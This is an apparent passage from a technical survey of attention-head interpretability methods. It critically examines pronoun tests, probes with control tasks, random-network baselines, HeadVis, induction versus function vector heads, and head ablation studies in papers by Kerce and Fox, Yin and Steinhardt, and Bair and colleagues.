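Heads can also differ for no useful reason. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simplified attention layer that must find one informative token among noise. It separately tracks how similar the heads are to one another and how well each head aligns with the hidden features that mark the informative token. With little training data and only a weak penalty on large weights, the heads differ because they fit accidents of the training sample, without picking up distinct features. An index of differences between heads would count this as specialisation.

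Catteau and colleagues trained small BERT models on datasets of different sizes and measured how often the best head's strongest attention linked a word to its grammatical parent. This rate rose sharply over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes, and the loss curves changed abruptly over the same range.

### The pronoun test

The pronoun test also compares attention with the text, by checking whether a head attends most strongly to a pronoun's correct antecedent. The head mentioned earlier is head 3 of layer 4 (L4.H3) in Kerce and Fox's constrained model. It attends most strongly to the correct antecedent 48.3% of the time, against 25–30% for heads in a dense model. *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), a companion paper from the same month, describes a test set of 29 instances in 13 short prompts.

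The companion paper reports the same head and the same 48.3%, but it gives 46.9% for the best head of a standard transformer. The difference is 1.4 percentage points, less than half of the 3.4 points that one pronoun in 29 represents. The 25–30% in the Dual-Stream paper seems to describe typical dense heads. If so, that paper compares one model's best head with another model's typical heads.

Kerce and Fox argue in the companion paper that the real difference is where the specialist heads are located. The constrained model's top five heads are all in layers 3 and 4 and score 37–48%, while the heads with the same numbers in the standard transformer score 5–13%. But head numbers don't correspond across models, because the heads of a layer start out interchangeable and the random starting weights determine which head takes on which job. The same paper includes a fairer comparison, the number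 of heads that score above 30%, which is 12 in the constrained model and 7 in the standard one.

The prompts also make it hard to tell whether a head is resolving the pronoun or following a simpler rule. Two of them are "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it" and the same sentence with the nouns reversed. The expected answer is "key" both times, although a box can also be used. Two other prompts are "Sarah and Tom went to the park. She played" and "The dogs and the cat ran. They stopped". A head that always attended to the first of the two nouns joined by "and" would get three of these four right. Kerce and Fox don't report how well this rule does on the whole set.

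The paper tests whether heads keep the same target when the nouns change places, and reports an average "stability" of 42% for the constrained model and 19% for the standard one. Its formula divides by the total number of heads, 36, but the percentages come from counts such as 6 out of 12 in the constrained model and 1 out of 4 in the standard one. The paper doesn't explain where the 12 and 4 come from. Out of all 36 heads, 8–17% are stable in the constrained model and 3% in the standard one. This still favours the constrained model, but the result rests on three pairs of sentences.

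### The best of 36 heads

Picking the best of 36 heads on 29 test items will produce a high score even if none of the heads is a specialist. Suppose every head had a true success rate of 30%. The probability that a given head gets at least 14 of the 29 right, which is 48.3%, would be

$$P(X \ge 14) = \sum_{k=14}^{29} \binom{29}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{29-k} \approx 0.0293 .$$

If the heads were independent, the probability that at least one of the 36 scored at least 48.3% would be $1-(1-0.0293)^{36} \approx 0.66$. With a true rate of 25%, it would be 0.18. A best score of 48.3% is therefore roughly what to expect from 36 unremarkable heads at the upper end of the reported range, and not very surprising at the lower end. Real heads are not independent, and heads that succeed on the same sentences amount to fewer separate attempts, which would reduce these probabilities somewhat.

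The companion paper reports a score of 46.9%, which is impossible with 29 items, where the nearest possible scores are 44.8% and 48.3%. The reported percentages fit 145 trials, or five times 29, with 70 correct answers for L4.H3 and 68 for the standard transformer's best head. The paper doesn't explain the factor of five. If the 145 trials were independent, the best of 36 heads with a true rate of 30% would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting 70 right, so luck would be a very unlikely explanation. If they were five passes over the same 29 items, they would be little better evidence than 29 trials, and the 66% would roughly stand.

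The two papers also describe models of different widths, trained on different texts (grade-school teaching material and TinyStories, a collection of simple stories), so it would be odd for the same head to reach exactly the same score in both. Perhaps the figure comes from a single model, but neither paper says so.

Picking the best head on half of the test prompts and reporting its score on the other half, with reworded versions of a sentence kept in the same half, would avoid most of the selection problem.

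### Stress-testing an attention pattern

Even when a head clearly attends to the right word, the cause may not be the expected one. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, a very small language model, one head put an average weight of 0.76 on the informative word when processing "lamb", 3.7 standard deviations above the average head. Its attention to that word also grew during training at about the time the model got better at separating the meanings.

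In all of these sentences, though, the informative word came directly before the ambiguous one. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted a filler, as in "friendly sort of lamb", and the head now attended mostly to "of", so it was largely a previous-token head. Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly", but it didn't attend to the informative word when that word was a verb, as in "He swung the bat". Pythia-410M, a larger model, had several heads that passed both tests. Rivière and Trott corrected their significance tests for the number of heads and training checkpoints they searched, which Kerce and Fox don't report doing.

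They then disabled the heads' attention by zeroing the query and key matrices, and measured how well the model's representations matched human judgements of whether two uses of a word were related. In the small model, disabling either of the two candidate heads weakened this match clearly more than disabling other heads in the same layer, even though neither was a general disambiguator. In the larger model, disabling the heads with the most robust attention had about a thirtieth of that effect, and no effect in the layer that best matched human judgements. Redundancy might explain this, as the larger model has 16 times as many heads. Either way, how well an attention pattern fit a description was a poor guide to how much the model relied on the head.

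### Whether attention explains anything

In 2019, researchers began a long argument over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. According to Kerce and Fox's summary, Jain and Wallace showed that one can change attention distributions dramatically without changing a model's predictions, and questioned their value as explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the answer depends on the definition of explanation, and that attention correlates with how much each input matters under suitable conditions.

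The formula for a head's output shows how both could be right. A head adds up values weighted by attention, so moving weight between two positions with the same value doesn't change the output. Take the head that put 73% of its weight on "Anna" and 4% on "because". Suppose an earlier head has already copied "female" to "because", and both positions have a value of 1 along the direction for "female". The head then writes 0.77 in that direction. Swapping the two weights leaves the 0.77 unchanged, although the attention picture now shows most of the weight on a conjunction.

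Attention weights don't explain a prediction if an explanation has to be the only set of weights that would produce it. But if an explanation only has to describe how the model produced this output on this run, it doesn't matter that other weights would have worked. The original weights are then part of the correct account, which also has to include the value vectors.

The frozen version of the Dual-Stream design rules out this example, but the same thing can still happen with two words that do share a property, such as "Anna" and "sister".

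### Trained probes and control tasks

Trained probes examine a head's output instead of its attention weights. A probe that recovers which person a pronoun refers to from head H's output $h$ can be as simple as

$$P(\text{first person named}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$.

A probe can score well just because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking this with a second task whose answers are random. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the recipe for part-of-speech tagging. One first assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might become a preposition, and then relabels the whole text with these tags. The language model can't have learned them, so a probe that predicts them must be memorising words.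 Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{Selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control task}}$$

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, low selectivity means one can't tell whether the probe used structure relevant to the task or spurious features. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes tagged parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks, but with higher selectivity. This is a good reason to use simple probes where they are accurate enough.

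*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a way to compare probing methods. It tests a method that extracts the property by prompting the model, and reports 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper faults the assumption behind control tasks that representations can't contain any information about random labels. If a label depends only on the word, a representation that identifies the word gives the probe most of what it needs to predict the label.

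*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the two tasks are fundamentally different. In a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, while in English it can be either. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, so a probe's performance on it is little evidence of how the probe would handle a task where context matters.

One answer is to design the control around the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. Probes are scored by the probability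 that they rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

The pronoun head would need a similar control for gender. One could shuffle the "first person" and "second person" labels among sentences with the same pronoun and the same order of male and female names. If gender determines the answer in every sentence, shuffling changes no labels and selectivity is zero. One would then need to add sentences like "Anna apologised to Maria because she", where the verb suggests the answer.

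### Erasing the information

Selectivity helps to establish that information is present, but the model may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests this by removing a property from the model's representation, passing what remains to the layer that predicts words, and measuring how much the predictions change. The paper finds that a high probing score does not mean that the model uses the property for its predictions.

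In the simplest case, the property lies along a single direction. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, one can erase the property from $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u .$$

The head described earlier writes 6 along one direction when the pronoun refers to the first name and 4 when it refers to the second. Erasure sets both to 0, so a probe can no longer tell the cases apart along that direction. But like zero ablation, it also removes the value of roughly 5 that later layers rely on in both cases, so it would be better to set the component to 5.

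A drop in performance after erasing a direction can have more than one cause. If the first-named person is usually a woman in the test sentences, the direction for "first-named person" will partly be a direction for "female", and erasing it will also damage gender agreement. A sensible control would be to erase a direction of similar size that is unrelated to the pronoun and check whether the predictions get worse by as much.

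### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods, with no correction for the number of comparisons, detected regions responding to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for neural networks by running the same analysis on a network with random weights. If the method finds the property there too, training can't explain the result.

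One of its experiments trained linear probes to recognise whether film reviews were positive, using BERT and 100 copies with random weights. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but they didn't do significantly better there than on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on the trained model only at the middle layers.

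This does not mean that the other layers lack the information. A random network still passes on a scrambled version of its input words, and a probe can often unscramble enough of it to beat guessing. Beating guessing therefore doesn't show that the model computes something rather than passing it along. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's representations of their names. Probes on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and adding random layers on top reduced this to about 38%. Probes on the trained layers did better than those on the random layers, and clearly better in the later layers, so the model had added something.

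The paper turns the comparison into a significance test. If $T$ is the score for the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores for $B$ random ones, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1} .$$

Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

Random weights would be too weak a baseline for L4.H3. Untrained heads usually spread their attention almost evenly, so nearly any trained head with a strong attention pattern could outscore them. Shuffled labels, which the paper also recommends for some purposes, would work better. One could mark a randomly chosen noun in each prompt as the "correct" antecedent, find which of the 36 heads scores highest on these labels, and repeat this 100 times. Using the highest score as $T$ each time would also correct for having chosen L4.H3 because it was the best of the 36.

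In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) shuffled a model's token embeddings, added noise to its attention scores and swapped positions. They report that the attention maps still looked linguistically structured, but they give no numbers, so the result is mainly a warning about judging such maps by eye.

Abdelhalim and colleagues do give numbers for a second experiment, which predicted features that people associate with words (for example, that a bee is small and stings) from BERT's word embeddings. On one dataset, the score was 0.25 with the real features, 0.10 with shuffled ones and 0.01 with random noise. The shuffled scores are less than half as high as the real ones, although the paper describes them as nearly the same. More worryingly, replacing each word's category with a wrong one lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23, so a good overall score on this test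 is poor evidence that the embeddings contain the right categories.

Random heads can serve as a baseline too. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) ranked the heads of Mistral-7B by how much of each head's output they could rebuild from the vectors the model uses to produce country names. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs while the model answered trivia questions. With 8 or more heads reversed, the model got noticeably worse at questions whose answers were countries, and declined more slowly on other questions. Reversing heads chosen at random from the same layers (ten sets) had no significant effect.

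They also tried a simpler ranking, which scores each head by how strongly its output directly favours country names. The heads selected this way were important, but reversing them hurt all answers equally. Both rankings would have looked successful if compared only with random heads. Only testing on questions about other things revealed that the simpler ranking had not found heads specialised for countries.

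### The same head on ordinary text

Pronoun prompts and probes test a head on material chosen for one hypothesis, so they miss whatever else the head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool from Anthropic for examining heads across a broad range of text. The tool shows the passages where a head is most active and can break down an attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Features are directions in the model's activations that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers applied the tool to Claude Haiku 3.5 and found that a head's behaviour across ordinary text rarely matched what a narrow task had suggested.

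One of the heads was already known to help the model track the width of a line of text. At the end of a line, it attends to the previous line break, and heads in the layer before it help by counting characters. On ordinary text, the head also turned out to connect the parts of numbers and long words that the model splits up. It attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

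The three apparent behaviours could have been a single one. To check, Luger and colleagues plotted the queries, keys and outputs for the head's strongest connections along the directions in which they varied most. Each behaviour formed a separate cluster in all three plots. A visible difference in such plots may not affect the attention score, so they treat the plots as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. They are still fairly confident that this head does several unrelated jobs.

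When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although the examples had suggested that it joins the parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. Neither the attention patterns nor the breakdown into features had indicated the 1986 limit.

Conversely, a narrow task can turn out to be one instance of a broader behaviour. Earlier work had identified a head that picks the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages where it was most active contained such questions. The head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

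Another head connects places with other places and people in a way that was hard to interpret from examples. In one sentence, it attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only non-European country in a list. Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences, each saying that five cities were in the same country when one of them was not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

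They traced this to the head's query and key matrices. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head converts them into queries and keys, the average cosine is −0.47 for a country's own cities and close to zero for cities elsewhere. The head therefore gives a country's own cities low scores, and softmax shifts the attention to the other tokens.

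This rule explains only part of what the head does on ordinary text, and one example shows why the rule is hard to see there. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and copied information about Zambia to the position of the "a". The later head was responding to this information, not to the word itself. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used each of the 51 other African countries instead, the median attention was 0.27.

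The pronoun test would have scored this head as attending to the wrong word. The same error could occur in an ordinary transformer whenever a head reads information about the antecedent from another position, so a low score on this test is weak evidence that a head has nothing to do with pronouns.

With HeadVis, Luger and colleagues study one pair of tokens at a time. They note that this hides any rule that depends on competition between tokens, such as attending to a name if there is one and otherwise to the nearest noun. A pronoun head could plausibly follow that rule.

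Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, have since announced a version of the tool covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on the website Neuronpedia, where users can list the heads that score highest on measures such as induction. This makes it much easier to see what a supposed specialist does on ordinary text. It also makes the best-of-36 problem worse, because someone who searches thousands of heads for a striking pattern will nearly always find one. They should test the pattern on new text before naming the head.

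## Removing heads and measuring performance on tasks

To find out what a model needs a particular head for, a researcher can remove the head and see which tasks the model gets worse at. This test is more direct than looking at average loss or an attention pattern, neither of which can show that need. Because each task has its own score, damage to a rare ability isn't averaged out over thousands of unrelated tokens. But the result still depends on which heads the researcher removes together, which other tasks they use for comparison, and how they decide that an answer is right.

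### Two explanations of in-context learning

The best-studied example is in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from the prompt without any change to the model's parameters. Given the prompt "hot: cold, up: down, tall:", a capable model continues with "short".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads formed just as in-context learning sharply improved. Removing the heads from small models took away much of their in-context learning. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

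They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones. They knew that many researchers instead mean few-shot learning by the term, in which a model learns a specific task from a handful of examples, as with the antonyms. They chose the loss-based measure because it is more general, and said that it correlates with performance on such tasks on average.

Researchers later found a second kind of head, the function vector head, that also seemed to explain few-shot learning. These heads output a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt's examples. Averaging their outputs over many antonym prompts and adding the result to a prompt without examples may make the model produce antonyms. To find out which kind of head matters more, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed both kinds from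 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

### Scoring and removing the two kinds of head

The induction score of Yin and Steinhardt uses 50 random tokens, $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$, followed by the same 50 tokens again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. If "cup" came before "nine" the first time, an induction head at the second "cup" should attend to the first "nine". The score is the average weight $a$ that the head puts on the token it should attend to:

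$$S_I = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

The function vector score measures an effect on answers instead. For each task $t$, one first records the head's average output $\bar{h}^t$ over normal prompts. One then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "down", and runs the model on this corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$ with the head's output replaced by $\bar{h}^t$. The score is how much the replacement raises the probability of the right answer $y$:

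$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, h := \bar{h}^t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

If the model gives "short" a probability of 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.12 after the replacement, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt.

For in-context learning itself, they used few-shot accuracy and also a version of the older measure, which they renamed the token-loss difference. It is the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, averaged over 10,000 texts:

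$$D = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others only 5–15% of the top induction heads were also top function vector heads. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing a model's strongest induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function vector heads too, and researchers may attribute the drop in performance to the wrong kind of head.

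When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads in order of induction score, they spared the top 2% by function vector score, and vice versa. They call this exclusion. They used mean ablation, replacing each removed head's output with its average over prompts from all the tasks, so a function vector head lost the information about which task the prompt demonstrated.

They also kept the tasks for choosing heads apart from the tasks for testing them. Of 37 existing tasks, they used 26 to compute function vector scores and held out 11. They added eight new ones, which gave 19 test tasks with 100 prompts each and ten worked examples per prompt. Without this split, a head could look important for few-shot learning in general because it helped on the very tasks that had selected it. (Four of the new tasks are variations on old ones, so the test set is less novel than its size suggests.)

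### Different measures pick out different heads

Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, as earlier studies had found. With exclusion, most of this effect disappeared:

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Falls substantially | Changes less |
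| Induction heads, sparing the top function vector heads | Falls about as much as with random heads, in models above 1 billion parameters | Changes more, in models above 345 million parameters |

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, meaning that one kind of damage impairs one ability more and a second kind impairs the other more. Either row alone would be weaker evidence. If removing function vector heads had lowered only few-shot accuracy, the reason might be that any serious damage lowers that measure first. Removing induction heads rules this out, because it affects the other measure and leaves few-shot accuracy nearly unchanged.

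The dissociation is clearer at some model sizes than at others. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. In the larger models, the gap between the two kinds on this measure narrowed as model size increased.

These results leave much of what Olsson and colleagues measured intact. Induction heads still matter for predicting late tokens better than early ones. But Yin and Steinhardt undermine the inference from this to few-shot learning, at least in larger models, because the advantage on late tokens does not track few-shot performance closely enough.

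The comparison favours function vector heads in one respect. They are chosen by their effect on answers to few-shot tasks and then tested on other few-shot tasks, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires an induction head's output to raise the logit of the token it attends to, which this score doesn't measure. The comparison would be fairer if induction heads were chosen by how much they help the model repeat a sequence.

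Exclusion is also incomplete, since it spares only the top 2% of heads by function vector score. A run that removes 20% of a model's heads by induction score still removes many with fairly high function vector scores. This overlap should have increased the damage from removing induction heads, so the lack of damage is more convincing.

Some in-context tasks do depend on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) had models predict artificial token sequences from patterns earlier in the prompt. With all induction heads zeroed, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did little better. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. This result does not necessarily conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's averages over natural-language tasks, because predicting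 such sequences is much closer to what induction heads do than supplying antonyms is.

The relative importance of induction heads and function vector heads also depends on the model's architecture and training. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary model of 3 billion parameters with two alternatives. One started shallow and gained depth during training by duplicating its layers, and the other applied the same block of layers twice. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in these two models than in the ordinary one, though function vector heads remained important.

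Their results also show that a model can score better on the token-loss difference, a measure of in-context learning, while predicting every part of the text worse. The model with repeated layers had a higher loss than the ordinary model throughout the text, but its loss fell more between the 50th and 500th tokens. If an ablation changes the token-loss difference, one has to look at the loss at both tokens to know what happened.

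A head's role can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of seven models and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later declined. One explanation is that learning induction helps these heads develop the more complex function vector mechanism. Another is that the heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. In that case, removing function vector heads with low induction scores should have little effect, but it still greatly reduced performance.

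### Opposing heads in the same group

Removing a group of heads shows only their net effect. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined candidate function vector heads in three models on a task with a hidden rule. Each prompt gives four pairs of numbers labelled A or B, and the model has to label a fifth pair. Under one rule, the label is A if the two numbers add up to more than 7.

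Wang calls the heads that supported the right label writers and those that supported the wrong one cancellers. Wang assigned these roles using one set of prompts, kept them fixed, and removed each group on 500 new prompts. In the smallest model, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together changed it by 0.00, so a researcher who had run only that test would have concluded that these heads do nothing for the task.

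Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But one group of cancellers supported the right answer when Wang tested the same heads on antonyms, so these heads are not harmful on every task. "Canceller" describes what a head does on a particular task, and most names for heads should be read the same way.

Accuracy and log-probability can also move in opposite directions. In one of the six combinations, removing both groups lowered the average margin between the right and wrong labels by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 points. This can happen with just two prompts. If the margin falls from 3 to 1 on one prompt, the answer stays right, and if it rises from −0.2 to 0.2 on the other, the answer becomes right. The average margin falls by 0.8, while accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

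### Finding task heads with random masks

The studies so far began with a particular kind of head. Researchers can also begin with a task and search for the heads it depends on, but testing heads one at a time is slow. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Suppose a search tries removing each head in turn, keeps the removal that lowers the score most, and repeats this with the remaining heads until five are gone. It would take about 5,120 runs of the benchmark.

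Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, got similar results with 100 to 200 runs by removing many heads at once. Each run zeroes a random set of heads, called a mask. For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, they used 100 masks that each removed 2% of the heads, or about 20, so each head was in about two masks. If only a few heads matter, most masks do little damage, and the masks that do a lot should have one of those heads in common.

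To work out which heads explain the damage, let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if mask $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise. Let $y_i$ be the benchmark score under mask $i$, $x_j$ the unknown effect of removing head $j$, and $\beta_0$ the score with no heads removed. A method called Lasso estimates the effects for $M$ masks:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

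The first term is small when the estimated effects add up to the measured scores. The second penalizes the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative effects are the candidates. The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 small would violate the second assumption.

Removing the top five heads for a task had large effects on that task. The last column gives the average change on four general benchmarks, which test sentence completion (HellaSwag), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), school science (ARC) and exam questions in many subjects (MMLU):

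| Model | Task | Intact score | Five heads removed | General benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 78.5 | 37.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 82.6 | 22.1 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short programs (MBPP) | 58.4 | 46.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Short programs (MBPP) | 36.0 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rhyming | 65.5 | 47.2 | −2.7 |

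Most of these tasks probably depend on fewer than five heads. In one run on Llama-3.1-8B, removing just the top maths head lowered the score from 78.5 to 50.4. Two maths heads, L15H13 and L16H21, appeared in the top five under all four search methods that Bair and colleagues tried. For programming, swearing and rhyming, only one head per task appeared in the top five under all four. With 100 masks, the method's top five included, on average, only a third of the top five from the exhaustive single-head search. A claim about "the five maths heads" should therefore be limited to L15H13 and L16H21.

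Earlier work offers independent support for L16H21 and L15H13. Bair and colleagues note that this work, on arithmetic in the same model, found L16H21 attending to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second.

Removing the maths heads also lowered scores on maths tasks that had not been used to find them. Removing the heads that Bair and colleagues found with word problems lowered the score on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, and removing those found with arithmetic lowered the score on word problems by 37.2. In the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, however, removing the word-problem heads lowered the score on word problems by 22.8 points and on arithmetic by only 2, so those heads probably don't do calculation.

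Other tests were less independent because they reused the prompts that Bair and colleagues had used to find the heads. For swearing, they found the heads with about half of their 12 prompts, then scored the result on all 12. For rhyming, they found the heads with 50 of 113 prompts and scored the result on all 113. The swearing score counts profanities in the output, so a model that started refusing or writing asterisks would also appear to have lost the ability.

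### Comparing the damage with other damage

As a control, Bair and colleagues removed five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B. This lowered the score on maths word problems by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so the 40.6-point drop from removing the chosen heads is clearly larger than removing five heads at random would explain. But the same random removals lowered the MMLU score by only 0.2 points. Long calculations seem easier to disrupt than exam questions, so a drop in maths alone is not yet a double dissociation, which would also require heads whose removal hurts performance on general benchmarks but not on maths.

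Random heads are a better control if they come from the same layers as the heads being tested. The two main maths heads are in the middle of the network, where a disturbance still has many layers to pass through, while random heads may come from any layer. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) removes the top 2% of heads in each layer by an induction-like score, then compares this with removing the same number of random heads in each layer. Yin and Steinhardt also tried random heads from particular layers, because function vector heads tend to be slightly deeper than induction heads.

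Ablation selectivity combines the target task and the other tasks in one number. It is the damage to the target minus the largest damage to any other task tested:

$$\text{Selectivity} = \Delta_{\text{target}} - \max_{j \neq \text{target}} \Delta_j$$

Applied to results from Bair and colleagues, in percentage points, it gives:

| Heads removed | Damage to target | Largest damage elsewhere | Selectivity |
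| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five maths heads, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 1.5 (ARC) | 39.1 |
| Five programming heads, Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.9 | 9.1 (HellaSwag) | 25.8 |
| Five rhyming heads, Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.7 | 9.9 (HellaSwag) | 17.8 |
| L1H29 alone, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 (maths) | 68.3 (programming) | 9.0 |

Using the largest damage instead of the average matters here because removing the rhyming heads lowered scores on the four general benchmarks by only 3.6 points on average, but by nearly 10 points on one of them. The largest damage still depends on which other tasks are tested. For the first three rows, the only other tasks tested were the general benchmarks, so the table can't show whether the maths heads also matter for programming.

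L1H29, in the last row, is what Bair and colleagues call a universal head. Removing it damages maths performance more than removing all five maths heads, but it also makes the model repeat sentences and give very low probabilities to every option in multiple-choice questions. Bair and colleagues filtered out such heads before reporting their main results. That is reasonable, but it qualifies their remark that the heads are specific even though the method never looks for specificity, because the filter had already removed some heads that were not specific.

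### When a score stops measuring the ability

A model can get a question wrong because it has trouble with the answer format, even if it has the relevant knowledge. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a single head, L0H14, lowered the score on MMLU from 60.4% to 23.7%, and on a test of hazardous biology from 64.5% to 23.4%. Both lower scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Someone who ran only the biology test might have concluded that the head was specialised for dangerous knowledge.

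Yet the model's performance hardly changed on maths, programming, sentence completion or the multiple-choice science questions in ARC. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head probably handles a question format. The ARC score probably held steady because standard test software compares the probabilities of full answers on ARC, whereas it has the model pick a letter on MMLU. Asking the same questions in both ways would show whether this explanation is right.

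Guessing also sets a floor on scores, and a task can't measure damage beyond that floor. The programming score of Qwen-2.5-14B fell from 36.0 to 0.0 in every run, so the damage was equivalent to at least 36 points. In the hidden-rule task, the smallest of Wang's models started at 54.6% with two possible answers, so reducing it to pure guessing would lower its score by less than 5 points. Scores near the maximum can also hide differences. In one image-matching task of Kapl and colleagues, all four designs reached almost 100% and could be distinguished only by how fast they learned.

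Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate their abilities in fewer heads, but floor effects complicate the comparison. Removing the maths heads lowered the three Llama models' scores by 22.8, 40.8 and 40.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest. The smallest model scored only 32.9 before removal, so it could not have lost more than that. As a share of the original score, the losses were 69%, 62% and 52%, which shrink as the models get larger. Neither comparison is quite fair, since the five heads removed are a smaller share of a larger model.

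With no heads removed, Qwen-2.5-14B solved 45.8% of the word problems, while the 7B and 3B versions solved 82.6% and 63.5%. The scoring software probably failed to recognise many of the 14B model's answers, since the largest model is unlikely to be the worst at school maths. If so, part of the effect of removing heads could be a change in how the model writes its answers.

### Language heads and the number of test questions

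Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, zeroed 384 heads of Aya-23-8B one at a time. After each removal, the model answered 500 reading questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Using the same questions in both languages is a good choice because differences in question difficulty can't be mistaken for differences between heads.

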